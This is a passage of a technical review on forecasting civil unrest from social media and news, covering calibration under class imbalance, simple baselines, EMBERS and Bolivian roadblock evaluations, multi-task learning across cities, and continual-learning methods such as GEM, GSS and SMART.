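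On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of the success rates on event days and quiet days. The model in the table would have 80 per cent accuracy and precision in every city, while a constant answer would have 50 per cent accuracy. In the city with a 10 per cent base rate, balancing the test set would move the model from 10 points behind always answering no to 30 points ahead, without any change to its forecasts. Balanced accuracy fairly summarises how well the model separates event days from quiet days, but it is not the share of days the model would get right in use, and the balanced precision is far too high as an estimate of precision in use.

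Balancing the training days changes the probabilities themselves. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the change from Bayes' rule. Let p be the true chance of an event given the day's tweets. Training keeps every event day but keeps each quiet day only with probability β. Among the days that remain, the chance of an event given the same tweets is

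p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Solving for p gives the formula that corrects the model's probabilities:

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

To make the classes equal in size, β must be the number of event days divided by the number of quiet days. That is 1/9 at a base rate of 10 per cent and about 1/32 at 3 per cent.

| True chance of an event | After balancing, base rate 10% | After balancing, base rate 3% |
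|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 25% |
| 3% | 22% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 78% |
| 30% | 79% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 97% |

A balanced model always gives a day of average risk a score of 50 per cent. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it therefore issues an alert whenever the risk is above the city's average, which may be on many days. In the city where protests occur on 10 per cent of days, a reader who treats a score of 79 per cent as a probability will expect a protest that has only a 30 per cent chance of happening. Balancing also worsens the Brier score. In the same city, a balanced model that has learned nothing forecasts 0.5 every day and scores 0.25, while a model that forecasts 0.1 every day scores 0.09.

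The formula requires that the choice of which quiet days to discard does not depend on their tweets, so it holds for random undersampling. It fails for SMOTE, a popular method that creates synthetic event days by interpolating between real ones, because the synthetic days change what a typical event day looks like as well as how common event days are. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction did not work for SMOTE.

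Liu compared the methods on five public datasets, none of them about unrest. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. But undersampling raised the F-measure slightly, from 0.530 to 0.555, so a researcher who looked only at that score would think it had helped.

In the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 negative cases for each positive one, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames this mainly on the tiny training set that remained, about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. That sample had the same distorted base rate, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The formula shows that the distortion alone could account for the whole gap, because it raises the predicted probability for an average case from 1.4 to 50 per cent.

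Small samples are still a serious problem for single cities. In SMART's 224-day training period, a city with events on 3 per cent of days would have about seven event days. Undersampling the days without events to match would leave about 14 days from which to learn hundreds of word weights.

Resampling can still help a model rank days correctly. It spreads low probabilities further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish, but the smaller sample makes each estimate noisier. In one simulation by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, where 5 per cent of cases were positive, the theory predicted a net benefit for 89 per cent of test points. For those points, balancing the classes raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75.

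Another remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve relating a model's raw outputs to observed outcomes in separate data. In Liu's tests, it reduced the gap for SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against applying it automatically after undersampling. They say it may be appropriate if it would have worked for the same model trained on all the data.

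### Four forecasts that need no tweets

A tweet model should beat at least four simple forecasts on the same city-days. All of them use only the event record.

**Always no** is strong wherever events are rare, for the reasons above. In a busy capital, the equivalent is always yes.

**The city's past rate** gives the same probability every day, equal to the share of days with an event in the training period. It has a good Brier score because it is neither too confident nor too cautious on average. It is even stronger when researchers pool several cities into one score. If a capital has events on 80 per cent of days and nine towns each have events on 5 per cent, predicting an event every day in the capital and never in the towns is right on 93.5 per cent of city-days, with a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent. Ranking city-days by past rate gives an AUC of 0.81. The past rate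 separates the capital from the towns but gives no information about which day a protest will happen. A model can get the same score by learning which city each set of tweets comes from.

**The weekday pattern** uses a separate past rate for each day of the week. It works because some protests recur weekly, like the marches by mothers of the disappeared. Muthiah and colleagues mention protests after Friday prayers in some countries with large Muslim populations. Suppose a record shows such a march on 80 per cent of Thursdays and other events on 5 per cent of the remaining days. Predicting an event every Thursday and none on other days is right on 93 per cent of days, compared with 84 per cent for never predicting one.

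The history-only baseline model in EMBERS also used the weekday. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that about two thirds of its combinations of weekday, place, group and type of event occurred only once in a typical three-month window. A few occurred as many as ten times, or nearly every week.

**Yesterday's label** predicts that each day will be like the day before. It works well because strikes and riots often last several days. If a city has events on 10 per cent of days and 60 per cent of event days are followed by another, this forecast is right on 92 per cent of days. Its precision and recall are both 60 per cent, so its alerts are correct about twice as often as those of the 80-per-cent model in the same city. It is more accurate than always predicting no event whenever more than half of event days are followed by another.

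Cadena and colleagues compared their cascade model with a logistic regression on the previous day's label and report that the cascade model did better in all three countries. This is the right kind of comparison, but the test lasted only 21 days, so one more correct or incorrect forecast changes the accuracy by almost five percentage points.

In a live system, yesterday's label may not exist yet, because newspapers often report a protest the next day and coders need time after that. *Increasing Lead Time and Granularity of Civil Unrest Prediction* (Meng and Srihari, 2019) reports that ACLED data arrive a week or more late. Tweets are available at once, so a tweet model that does no better than yesterday's label could still be useful as a substitute for it. To make that case, a researcher would have to give the baseline only the labels that would have been available at the time of the forecast.

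A baseline can be much harder to beat in one country than in another. For IARPA's Mercury Challenge, Meng and Srihari used political tweets and economic data to forecast the number of protests in Egypt and Jordan three days ahead. The benchmark was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its past values. Their neural network did better than ARIMA in all six scoring periods in Egypt, but worse in five of the six in Jordan. They comment that the base rate is hard to beat.

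Five of the periods started on the same day and overlapped, so the five defeats in Jordan are weaker evidence than five independent results would be. By the end of the longest period, the two methods were practically tied, at 0.6999 and 0.6993 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The easy wins in Egypt may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because the benchmark had learned only from data before the challenge. An updated version might have scored much higher than 0.27 to 0.39.

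Meng and Srihari sorted days in Cairo and Amman into three classes by number of events. About 99 per cent of days had fewer than two events, so we would expect their two-month test to include less than one day in the highest class.

### EMBERS against its own history

The EMBERS team published each model's average quality score, out of 4, for one month. Across the ten countries, the history-only model scored 3.0. Dynamic query expansion, which uses only tweets, scored 2.97, and the planned-protest model scored 2.76.

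The two methods tied overall, but the results varied widely by country. Query expansion did better in five countries, including Brazil (3.31 against 3.0) and Mexico (3.26 against 3.11). History did better in the other five, with its largest lead in Chile (2.87 against 1.88). Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela have a lot of activity on Twitter.

Tweets may still add something to the forecasts. Quality covers only alerts that matched an event, so the scores don't show how many events each model predicted, or whether the two models predicted the same ones. The history-only model also could not forecast a new kind of protest until it had appeared in the GSR twice. However, the tweet model's score may partly reflect history, because EMBERS filled gaps in its alerts from past GSR events. The result does show that an alert can look convincing, with a plausible city,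 group and reason, when the system has no evidence of the coming protest.

The team also compared the full system with a separate base-rate model, which issued alerts at the rate events had occurred over the previous three months. The full system's average quality was higher by about 0.4 under lenient matching and by about 1.0 with the 300-kilometre limit. The gap probably widens because the distance limit removes many of the base-rate model's lucky matches. The paper omits the details of this comparison, including the base-rate model's precision and recall.

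Muthiah and colleagues add that from April to November 2013, EMBERS issued almost twice as many alerts with a perfect score of 4 as the base-rate model did. This is better evidence of detailed foresight than an average score, since a perfect score requires the exact date, place, group and type. But a system that issues more alerts has more chances of a perfect score, and they do not report how many alerts each system issued.

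Both comparisons suggest that EMBERS had skill beyond repeating the recent past, though they don't show how much of it came from tweets.

### Surprising events

A forecaster can do well on routine protests by repeating the past, so the EMBERS team also tested the events that the past would not have suggested. To find them, it used a maximum-entropy filter. "Maximum entropy" here means choosing the expected pattern that assumes as little as possible beyond a few known totals. The filter worked as follows:

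1. Sort the GSR events of the last three months into a cube, with one cell for each combination of country, protesting group and type of event.
2. Calculate the expected share of each cell from the totals along the sides of the cube.
3. Scale the expected counts so that they add up to the number of events in the current month.
4. Mark a cell as surprising if its actual count differs from the expected one by more than five standard deviations.

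If only the totals for each country, group and type are known, the expected share of a cell is the product of its three shares. Suppose Brazil had 20 per cent of recent events, people in education took part in 25 per cent and wages were the reason for 40 per cent. Wage protests by Brazilian teachers and students would then be expected to make up 2 per cent of all events, or six in a month with 300. If events occur independently and at random, the standard deviation is about 2.4, and the filter would mark the cell as surprising at 19 or more events.

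The scaling in step 3 makes the filter detect changes in the mix of protests, so no cell would stand out if unrest doubled everywhere at once. The cube also has no dimension for cities or days, so the filter can locate a surprise only to a country and a month.

Muthiah and colleagues list 13 surprising country-months between May 2013 and October 2014, including Brazil in June 2013, Venezuela in February 2014, and Mexico in October 2014, after the disappearance of 43 students. They report that EMBERS consistently forecast these surges and the base-rate model could not. In the earlier evaluation by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, EMBERS had an advantage of nearly 0.5 over the base-rate model during the uprising of June 2013, but the two performed comparably in November 2013, a fairly normal month.

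The base-rate model's poor recall is largely a result of how the team chose the events. The model issues alerts at the rate of the past three months, but the filter selects events where their number far exceeds that rate. In the example, the model would issue about six alerts for a cell with at least 19 events. Even if all six were right, they would cover no more than 32 per cent of the events, unless alerts about other Brazilian protests happened to match some of the rest.

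EMBERS's recall on the same events is still informative, because a system that only repeated the past would have had the same trouble, and EMBERS evidently did not. During the Brazilian protests, about 68 per cent of its alerts came from the planned-protest model, which suggests that it was detecting real calls to protest.

The test doesn't count false alarms about surges. The filter includes only surges that happened, so a system that predicted an uprising every month would have excellent recall. EMBERS sometimes overpredicted, as in Colombia in February 2015, when it forecast more truckers' protests than took place. A fuller test would also take every month in which EMBERS predicted a surge and count how often one followed.

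A baseline that used a shorter window of past data would be harder to beat. Four of the 13 entries are the second month of a surge already on the list, such as Brazil in July 2013 and Venezuela in March 2014. Repeating the previous week's protest count as the forecast would have missed the start of the Brazilian protests and then caught up, which is roughly what EMBERS did.

### Roadblocks in Bolivia

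Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) include this kind of baseline in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, which forecasts whether protesters will block any of six major Bolivian highways one to seven days ahead. The labels come from the national road authority, so they don't depend on which protests newspapers choose to cover. The forecasts use about 387,000 news headlines from 2020 to 2026 rather than tweets. They are for the country as a whole because more than 90 per cent of the headlines don't name the road.

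The researchers converted each headline into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then averaged them for each day, giving more weight to headlines about roadblocks. Their main model combined these averages and the volume of news with Prophet, a forecasting tool they used to fit weekly and yearly cycles. They tested the model on 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026, retraining it each time on earlier days only.

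One benchmark was SARIMA, a version of ARIMA with a weekly cycle. It uses only the record of past roadblocks, so it works like a combination of yesterday's label and the weekday pattern. The next table gives results for forecasts one day ahead. The rows for constant forecasts are calculated from the published counts of 725 days with a roadblock and 1,036 without.

| Forecast | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | F-measure |
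|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0.50 | 0.412 | 58.8% | 0 |
| Always yes | 0.50 | 0.588 | 41.2% | 0.583 |
| Overall rate (41%) every day | 0.50 | 0.242 | – | – |
| Headlines only | 0.514 | 0.243 | 41.2% | 0.584 |
| Prophet only | 0.628 | 0.247 | 50.5% | 0.591 |
| Prophet and headlines | 0.677 | 0.220 | 60.3% | 0.617 |
| SARIMA | 0.704 | 0.223 | 63.7% | 0.638 |

Combining Prophet with headlines gave a Brier score about 9 per cent lower than forecasting the overall rate every day. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti emphasise the 10.9 per cent reduction relative to Prophet alone, but that is a weak standard because Prophet alone did worse than forecasting the overall rate. The combined model's accuracy is only 1.5 points above always answering no, and its F-measure is only 0.034 above always answering yes. The researchers chose each model's threshold to maximise the F-measure on the test days themselves,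 which favours frequent alerts and somewhat inflates the F-measures. At its chosen threshold, the headlines-only model answered yes on all but one day.

SARIMA used no headlines, yet it did better than the combined model on three of the four measures. The researchers' explanation is that a road blocked today is much more likely than usual to be blocked tomorrow. SARIMA's one weakness was that its probabilities were often too extreme. The combined model had gone through Platt scaling, but the paper describes no such step for SARIMA, so a recalibrated SARIMA might have had the better Brier score too.

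The headlines helped more with forecasts further ahead. For forecasts three or more days ahead, the full hybrid, a close variant of the combined model, had significantly lower squared errors than SARIMA. At seven days, though, the combined model's Brier score was 0.239, barely better than the 0.242 from always forecasting the overall rate, and SARIMA again had the higher AUC (0.606 against 0.578).

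Another benchmark, a machine-learning model whose inputs included the labels from one, two, three and seven days earlier, had an AUC of 0.474, which is worse than guessing. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti take this to confirm that past roadblocks alone are not enough for a forecast. But SARIMA reached 0.704 using the same history, so a fault in the benchmark is a more likely explanation.

Headlines about a whole country differ from tweets about one city, and roadblocks may last longer than an ordinary march. The comparison is still a reason for caution about SMART and the 2015 multi-task models, because they forecast one day ahead, and at that range forecasts based on Bolivia's record of past roadblocks were hardest to beat.

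## Cities as learning tasks: alone, together or in sequence

A thousand tweets containing the word "protest" amount to one for every 5,000 residents in a city of five million, but one for every ten in a town of 10,000. Zhao and colleagues use a similar comparison to show that the same count can mean much more in a small city than in a metropolis. Giving each city its own model would solve this problem, but the models for small cities would have few recorded events to learn from.

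Researchers treat learning to forecast for one city as a task. They have trained a model for each city alone, trained the models for all cities together so that they share information (multi-task learning), and trained one model on the cities in sequence (continual learning).

### One regression per city

For the first arrangement, Zhao and colleagues used LASSO, the sparse regression that EMBERS applied to keyword counts. For each city l, it looks for the weights w that minimise

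Σ_t (w · X(l, t) − Y(l, t+1))² + ρ Σ_j |w_j|

The first sum is the squared error over the training days. The second is the penalty that sets many weights to zero, and ρ controls its strength.

The penalty is necessary because there were about 2,000 keyword counts and only 184 training days. At a base rate of 3 per cent, only about six of those days would come before an event. Suppose the use of a word unrelated to protest jumps at random on one day in ten. The chance that it jumps on at least three of the six days is 1.6 per cent. With 2,000 such words, about 32 would do so by chance, and LASSO could not distinguish them from real warning signs.

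The words LASSO selected for smaller cities suggest that this happened. The first three listed for Cuernavaca, Mexico, are "complaint", "gunfire" and "tranquility", while the best joint model's are "police", "protest" and "struggle".

### Sharing the choice of words

Evidence from a second city removes most of the words that pass the test by chance. If the second city also has six such days and its tweets are independent of the first city's, an irrelevant word has about a 0.025 per cent chance of passing in both. Out of 2,000 such words, an average of 0.5 would pass in both cities.

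Multi-task learning builds this idea into the penalty. Let W be a table of weights with one row for each word and one column for each city. The joint model minimises the total squared error for all cities plus ρ times the l2,1 norm of W:

‖W‖₂,₁ = Σ_j √(Σ_l W(j, l)²)

For each word j, the formula squares the weights in all cities, adds them up and takes the square root. This gives the length of the row, and the norm is the sum of these lengths. Zhao and colleagues also added a small penalty on the squared weights to make the solution more stable.

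Training alternates between adjusting the weights to fit the data and shrinking them. LASSO shrinks each weight separately, while the l2,1 penalty shrinks each row as a whole. The table shows one shrinking step for three invented words, in which LASSO moves every weight 0.25 closer to zero and the l2,1 penalty shortens every row by 0.35. The two amounts can differ because researchers tune them separately.

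| Word | Before (capital, small city) | After LASSO | After the l2,1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| protest | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| march | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.15, 0 | 0.06, 0.02 |
| water | 0, 0.30 | 0, 0.05 | 0, 0 |

For the small city, LASSO selects "protest" and "water". The l2,1 penalty drops "water", which has no support in the capital's data, and keeps "march", which has a lot. Both cities use the same words, but each has its own weights, so a hundred tweets can still count for more in the small city than in the capital.

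The best joint model in the 2015 study replaced this penalty with quotas. After each adjustment, it kept a fixed number of the longest keyword rows and set the rest to zero. It did the same with 20 counts based on dynamic query expansion, which finds new protest vocabulary each day. These counts had a separate quota of one, so the model always used some new vocabulary.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Constrained Multi-Task Learning Models for Spatiotemporal Event Forecasting*, found that the score could change sharply with the number of keywords allowed, so they developed a version that uses the l2,1 penalty for keywords and a quota only for the new vocabulary.

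### What joint training gained

The 2015 study trained its models on the second half of 2012 and tested them on January to May 2013. It used a strict matching rule: a forecast matched an event only if both had the same city and date. The 2017 study used the same data with a logistic version of the joint models. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks an event day above a quiet day. The table compares three methods: a separate LASSO for each city, a simple combination of query expansion and LASSO, and the 2015 study's best joint model.

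| Country | F-measure: LASSO | F-measure: combination | F-measure: joint | AUC: LASSO | AUC: combination | AUC: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Venezuela | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Paraguay | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| All four | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.70 | – | – | – |

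Joint training raised the overall F-measure from 0.43 to 0.70. The improvement came from recall, which rose from 0.30 to 0.71, while precision fell slightly from 0.73 to 0.69. The separate models issued few alerts, and a lower alert threshold might have improved their F-measure without joint training. But the joint model's AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.12 to 0.20 higher than LASSO's in every country.

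The basic joint model, with the l2,1 penalty and the same inputs as LASSO, had an F-measure of 0.62. Sharing the choice of words between cities therefore accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.27 gain over LASSO, and the quotas account for the other 0.08.

In Venezuela, the best joint model had an F-measure of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the simple combination, which issued an alert when enough tweets contained the day's protest vocabulary and otherwise used LASSO's forecast. This is weak evidence against sharing information across cities. With keyword counts alone, sharing doubled the F-measure from 0.30 to 0.60, and the score fell only when the joint models also used that vocabulary. The joint model also had a higher AUC than the combination.

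A more serious weakness is that neither study included a forecast based on each city's past rate or on yesterday's label. LASSO was a weak baseline, particularly in Brazil, where its AUC of 0.48 was no better than guessing. The Brazilian results are also hard to reconcile. A joint model with only keyword counts had a respectable F-measure of 0.65 in 2015, but its logistic version had an AUC of 0.43 in 2017.

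A later test showed a much smaller advantage for multi-task learning. In *Multi-resolution Spatial Event Forecasting in Social Media*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained models on data from 2013 and tested them on data from 2014, allowing a forecast to be up to two days early. Across the eight countries listed, the city-level F-measure averaged about 0.43 for multi-task learning and 0.41 for LASSO. LASSO did better in Ecuador and El Salvador.

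One possible reason is that a full year of training data gave each city more events of its own, which left less to gain from sharing. But the paper describes separate LASSO models for each spatial level (city, state and country), which may mean one model for all cities rather than one per city. In that case the test would not compare joint training with training each city alone.

Models can also use geography to share information between cities. The same paper's own model also learns from state and country data, and if it forecasts no event in a state, it must forecast none in that state's cities. It averaged about 0.44. *Incomplete Label Multi-Task Ordinal Regression for Spatial Event Scale Forecasting* (Gao and Zhao, 2018) added the assumption that the scale of events follows similar patterns in nearby places.

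### Niterói

On 17 March 2013, the GSR recorded events in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Niterói, a smaller city across the bay from Rio. Niterói had no training examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, the best joint model forecast all three events, while LASSO missed the one in Niterói and the basic joint model forecast only the one in Rio. They explain that joint training can estimate a model for a city without examples by using data from other cities.

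The published formula does not support this explanation. Without examples, Niterói adds nothing to the squared error. The penalty on squared weights still applies to its column, so setting every weight in it to zero minimizes the total. A linear model with zero weights gives a score of zero every day, whatever people tweet. Either the researchers must have done something more, such as using another city's weights, or "no training sample" must mean something less strict.

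A different penalty could do what Zhao and colleagues describe. They cite a method by Evgeniou and Pontil that keeps the weights of all tasks close to one another, so a city without data would get weights similar to those of the other cities. This would be a reasonable start, although weights suited to large cities may be too small for a town.

The Niterói result is one correct forecast on one day. Judging it requires knowing how many false alarms the model issued for the city during the other months.

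### One model, city after city

In the sequential arrangement, a single model trains on all of city A's examples, then on city B's, and so on, without full access to the earlier data. This risks catastrophic forgetting, where training on later tasks worsens performance on earlier ones.

A simple example is a model with two weights, whose inputs are the numbers of tweets, in hundreds, that contain "march" and "strike". City A has 200 tweets with "march" and 100 with "strike" on the day before a protest, so its input is (2, 1) and its label is 1. City B has 100 tweets with "march", all about a carnival parade, and none with "strike". Its input is (1, 0), and its label is 0 because nobody protests the next day. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and issues an alert if the score is at least 0.5.

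| Training | Weight of "march" | Weight of "strike" | Score for A (should be 1) | Score for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| City A, then city B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

After training on city A, the model gets A exactly right. Training on city B, where "march" does not signal a protest, then reduces that word's weight to zero. The weight of "strike" does not rise to compensate, because city B has no tweets with that word. The score for A falls to 0.2, and the model would now miss the protest. The two cities don't conflict, since the pair of weights in the last row is right for both.

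Some cities conflict as learning tasks. A thousand tweets may be routine in a metropolis but unusual in a town, yet a single model that receives identical counts from both must give them the same score. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) supply a task descriptor with each example, such as the task's number, which lets a model treat identical inputs differently. Dividing each count by the city's usual count might also help.

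One of their experiments tests all three arrangements. It has 20 tasks, each with 1,000 images of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence, so forgetting makes it negative. These are the results when the models went through each task's data five times:

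| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone: a small network for each task | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Together: one network, all tasks shuffled | 0.89 | – |
| In sequence: one network, no memory | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| In sequence: one network with GEM | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The networks trained alone were at a disadvantage because each had only a twentieth as many hidden units as the single network. Without a memory, the single network forgot more with extra training. Its average accuracy was 0.53 after one pass through each task's data and 0.43 after five.

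### Replay

The simplest protection is to keep some old examples in a replay buffer and mix them with the new ones. In the two-city example, the model could train on A's stored example, then on B's, and repeat. If each step fully corrects the error on its example, A's score rises from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 over three rounds. The third round restores the alert, and further rounds bring the weights closer to the joint solution.

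The buffer has a limited size, so it needs a rule for which examples to keep. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. Once a buffer of M examples is full, the nth example enters with probability M/n and replaces a stored one at random. With 12 cities, 300 examples per city and a buffer of 300, each city would end up with about 25 stored examples.

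### The gradient constraint in GEM

GEM, or Gradient Episodic Memory, uses stored examples to check each update instead of training on them directly. Its goal is to reduce the error on the new task without increasing the error on any earlier one. The gradient is the direction in the space of weights in which the error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. GEM proceeds as follows:

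1. Compute the gradient g for the new city's examples.
2. Compute a gradient g_k for the stored examples of each earlier city k.
3. Check that g · g_k is at least zero for every earlier city. A negative value means that the update would increase that city's error.
4. If every city passes, update the weights with g. Otherwise, use the closest vector to g that passes every check.

If only one earlier city fails, the closest vector is

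g̃ = g − ((g · g_k) / (g_k · g_k)) g_k

In the example, training on city A ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The first small step on city B passes the check because A's error is zero, which makes its gradient zero too. Suppose this step lowers the weight of "march" to 0.3. A's score is then 0.8. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients are g = (0.3, 0) for B and g_A = (−0.4, −0.2) for A. Their dot product is negative (−0.12), so the next step fails the check.

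The formula replaces g with (0.06, −0.12). Moving against this direction lowers the weight of "march" and raises that of "strike" by twice as much, which leaves A's score unchanged. Repeated steps bring the weights to 0 for "march" and 0.8 for "strike". City B's score is then 0, as it should be, and A's is 0.8, well above the threshold. Training with GEM therefore picks up the connection with "strike", which ordinary sequential training did not.

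With many earlier cities, finding the closest vector means solving a small optimisation problem with one unknown per earlier city. This is manageable even for a network with a million weights, but GEM must still compute a gradient for every earlier city at every step. In the digit experiments, training took 77 to 135 seconds with GEM and 11 seconds for the same network without it.

GEM's score in the rotated-digit experiment also required a large memory. GEM stored 5,120 of the 20,000 training images, or about a quarter. In a test with photographs, cutting the memory from 5,120 images to 200 reduced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.49.

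### Choosing examples by their gradients

GEM divides its memory equally among the tasks and keeps the most recent examples from each. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduced GSS, a method that does not need to know where one task ends and the next begins. In GEM's terms, every old example constrains the next update. GSS aims to keep the few examples whose constraints come closest to those of the full set.

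Two examples with similar gradients impose nearly the same constraint, so storing both wastes space. GSS therefore looks for examples whose gradients point in different directions. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The cheaper of its two versions works as follows:

1. Compute the new example's gradient and compare it with those of ten random examples in the buffer.
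2. Take the highest cosine and add 1. This is the example's score, and a low score means that the example is unusual.
3. If the buffer has room, store the example and its score.
4. If the buffer is full, consider the new example only if its score is below 1. Pick a stored example at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked.
5. Replace it with probability C/(C + c), where C is the stored example's score and c is the new one's.

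If the stored example has a score of 1.8 and the new one 0.6, the chance of replacement is 1.8/2.4, or 75 per cent. One drawback of favouring diversity is that a day with the wrong label can also have an unusual gradient. The mathematical argument for GSS assumes that there are no such outliers.

### Are these methods better than simple replay?

GSS does much better than some simple methods, but the margin depends on how fair the comparison is. In a test with handwritten digits and a buffer of 300 examples, its faster version reached 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 38 per cent for a random buffer. But this random method strongly favoured recent examples. In a similar test with photographs, the random buffer of 1,000 finished with 849 images from the last of five tasks and only 24 from the first three combined.

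Reservoir sampling is a better baseline because it does not favour recent examples. Aljundi and colleagues compared it with GSS when one digit task had 2,000 examples and the other four had 200 each. GSS reached 78 per cent and reservoir sampling 69 per cent. With a buffer of 300, reservoir sampling would keep only about 21 examples from each small task, so this test targets its main weakness. That weakness largely disappears when every city has about the same number of training examples, as Gao and colleagues arranged for SMART.

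Aljundi and colleagues also compared GEM-style constraints with ordinary replay, using the same selection method for both:

| Buffer size | Constraints | Ordinary replay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| 200 | 83.4% | 78.9% |

Constraints made better use of each stored example, but ordinary replay with 200 examples did better than constraints with 100. Storing twice as many examples usually takes fewer resources than the extra computation that constraints require, and the researchers used ordinary replay in their main experiments.

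These direct comparisons date from 2019. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses gradient-based selection in a different role, while training a language model on four tasks in sequence. From each batch of new data, the method discards examples with unusually high or low error, then keeps a fifth of the batch, choosing examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. In tests that kept between a tenth and two fifths of each batch, attacks on the model succeeded 2.7 to 6.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8 per cent for random selection and 16.6 per cent for the baseline.

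This shows that gradients can still be a useful guide in 2026, but not that GEM or GSS is better than simple replay. The method selects new training data rather than old examples for a buffer, and it prefers typical examples, whereas GSS prefers unusual ones. City forecasts still need replay with a fair random buffer as a baseline.

### Does a forecaster need the sequence?

The usual reason for training in sequence is that the earlier data are too large to keep, but this hardly applies to daily word counts. Gao and colleagues used 10 to 15 cities per country, with about 300 training examples each. Even with 2,000 counts per example, 15 cities would produce nine million numbers, or about 36 megabytes. The 161 million tweets in the 2015 multi-task study would take up about 80 gigabytes at 500 bytes each, which fits on an ordinary disk.

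Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. In 2015, the joint models took 8 to 11 seconds to train and LASSO took 7. In the 2017 study, the best joint model trained on 40 locations in under 10 seconds on a powerful machine. A forecaster could retrain models of this size every morning. Learning cities in sequence would save more time with large neural networks, where retraining on everything may take days, though GEM's extra computation would offset some of the saving.

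Researchers can add a new city without training on cities in sequence. With joint training, they can add a column for the city to the table of weights and train again. Once the city has a few examples, the words selected for all the cities will help forecast its unrest. A single model trained in sequence can make forecasts for a new city immediately, because it uses the same weights everywhere, but so can a single model trained on all the earlier cities together.

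Privacy is a better reason, but it does not clearly favour the methods described here. If a law or a contract requires researchers to delete tweets after a certain time, they can't train on them again. GEM and GSS keep old data in a replay buffer, so they may break the same rule. Keeping only daily counts might be acceptable, although in a town with five relevant tweets a day, even counts could identify one person.

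Some sequential methods, such as elastic weight consolidation, store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit experiment, it reached an accuracy of 0.61 after five passes, compared with 0.89 for GEM, which does store examples. A strict deletion rule could therefore reduce accuracy a lot.

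Removing the influence of a user's tweets can even be harder with sequential training than with joint training. Suppose a user in the first city asks for this. With joint training, the researchers can delete the tweets, recalculate the counts and train again. With sequential training, they would have to retrain on every city from the first onward, which they can't do if they no longer have the data.

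The case for training a model on cities in sequence is strongest when no single organisation may hold all the data. City authorities might be forbidden to exchange tweets but allowed to pass a model from one to the next, each training it on local data. The order would matter, because the model would probably forecast best for the last city. Aljundi and colleagues found such a pattern with ten image tasks and a random buffer, where accuracy was 67 per cent on the first task and 85 per cent on the last.

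Public tweets normally arrive from all the cities every day, whereas a model that learns city by city goes through months of data from one city before it returns to the first day for the next. The sequence is therefore mainly a test of how well a method retains what it has learned. Measuring how much performance is lost by training in sequence requires a comparison with a model trained on all the cities together, like the one in the digit experiment. Gao and colleagues compared SMART with GEM, GSS and other sequential methods, but not with joint training.

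## The SMART method and its test in five countries

SMART (Schematic Memory Persistence and Transience) trains one neural network on a country's cities in sequence and tries to control what the network forgets. Gao and colleagues argue that a system with limited memory and an unlimited supply of tasks has to forget something, so a good method should forget what it needs least. They take the idea of schematic memory from neuroscience, where it means a memory that keeps the outline of an experience and leaves out most of the details.

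Here an experience is one day in one city, and the details are keyword counts that don't help to forecast unrest. If the network ends up using only 120 of several hundred keywords, SMART can store just those 120 counts for each old example, so more examples fit in the same space.

### The objective

Each connection in a neural network has a weight, and w stands for all the weights together. Without its technical details, SMART's objective for a new city has this form:

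minimise E_new(w) + α S(w) + β P(w)

subject to E_k(w) ≤ E_k(w_old) for every earlier city k

E_new is the error on the new city's examples, and E_k is the error on the stored examples from city k. The weights before training on the new city are w_old. The penalty S makes the network sparse, the penalty P protects important connections, and α and β set their respective strengths. Gao and colleagues call the constraint "backward positive transfer". Like the constraint in GEM, the method that checks each update against stored examples, it is meant to prevent learning a new city from increasing the error on an old one.

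### Storing part of an example

To stop a keyword from affecting the forecast, the sparsity penalty has to set the weight of every connection from that keyword into the network to zero. The l2,1 penalty in the 2015 joint models similarly shrank a word's weights in all cities as a group.

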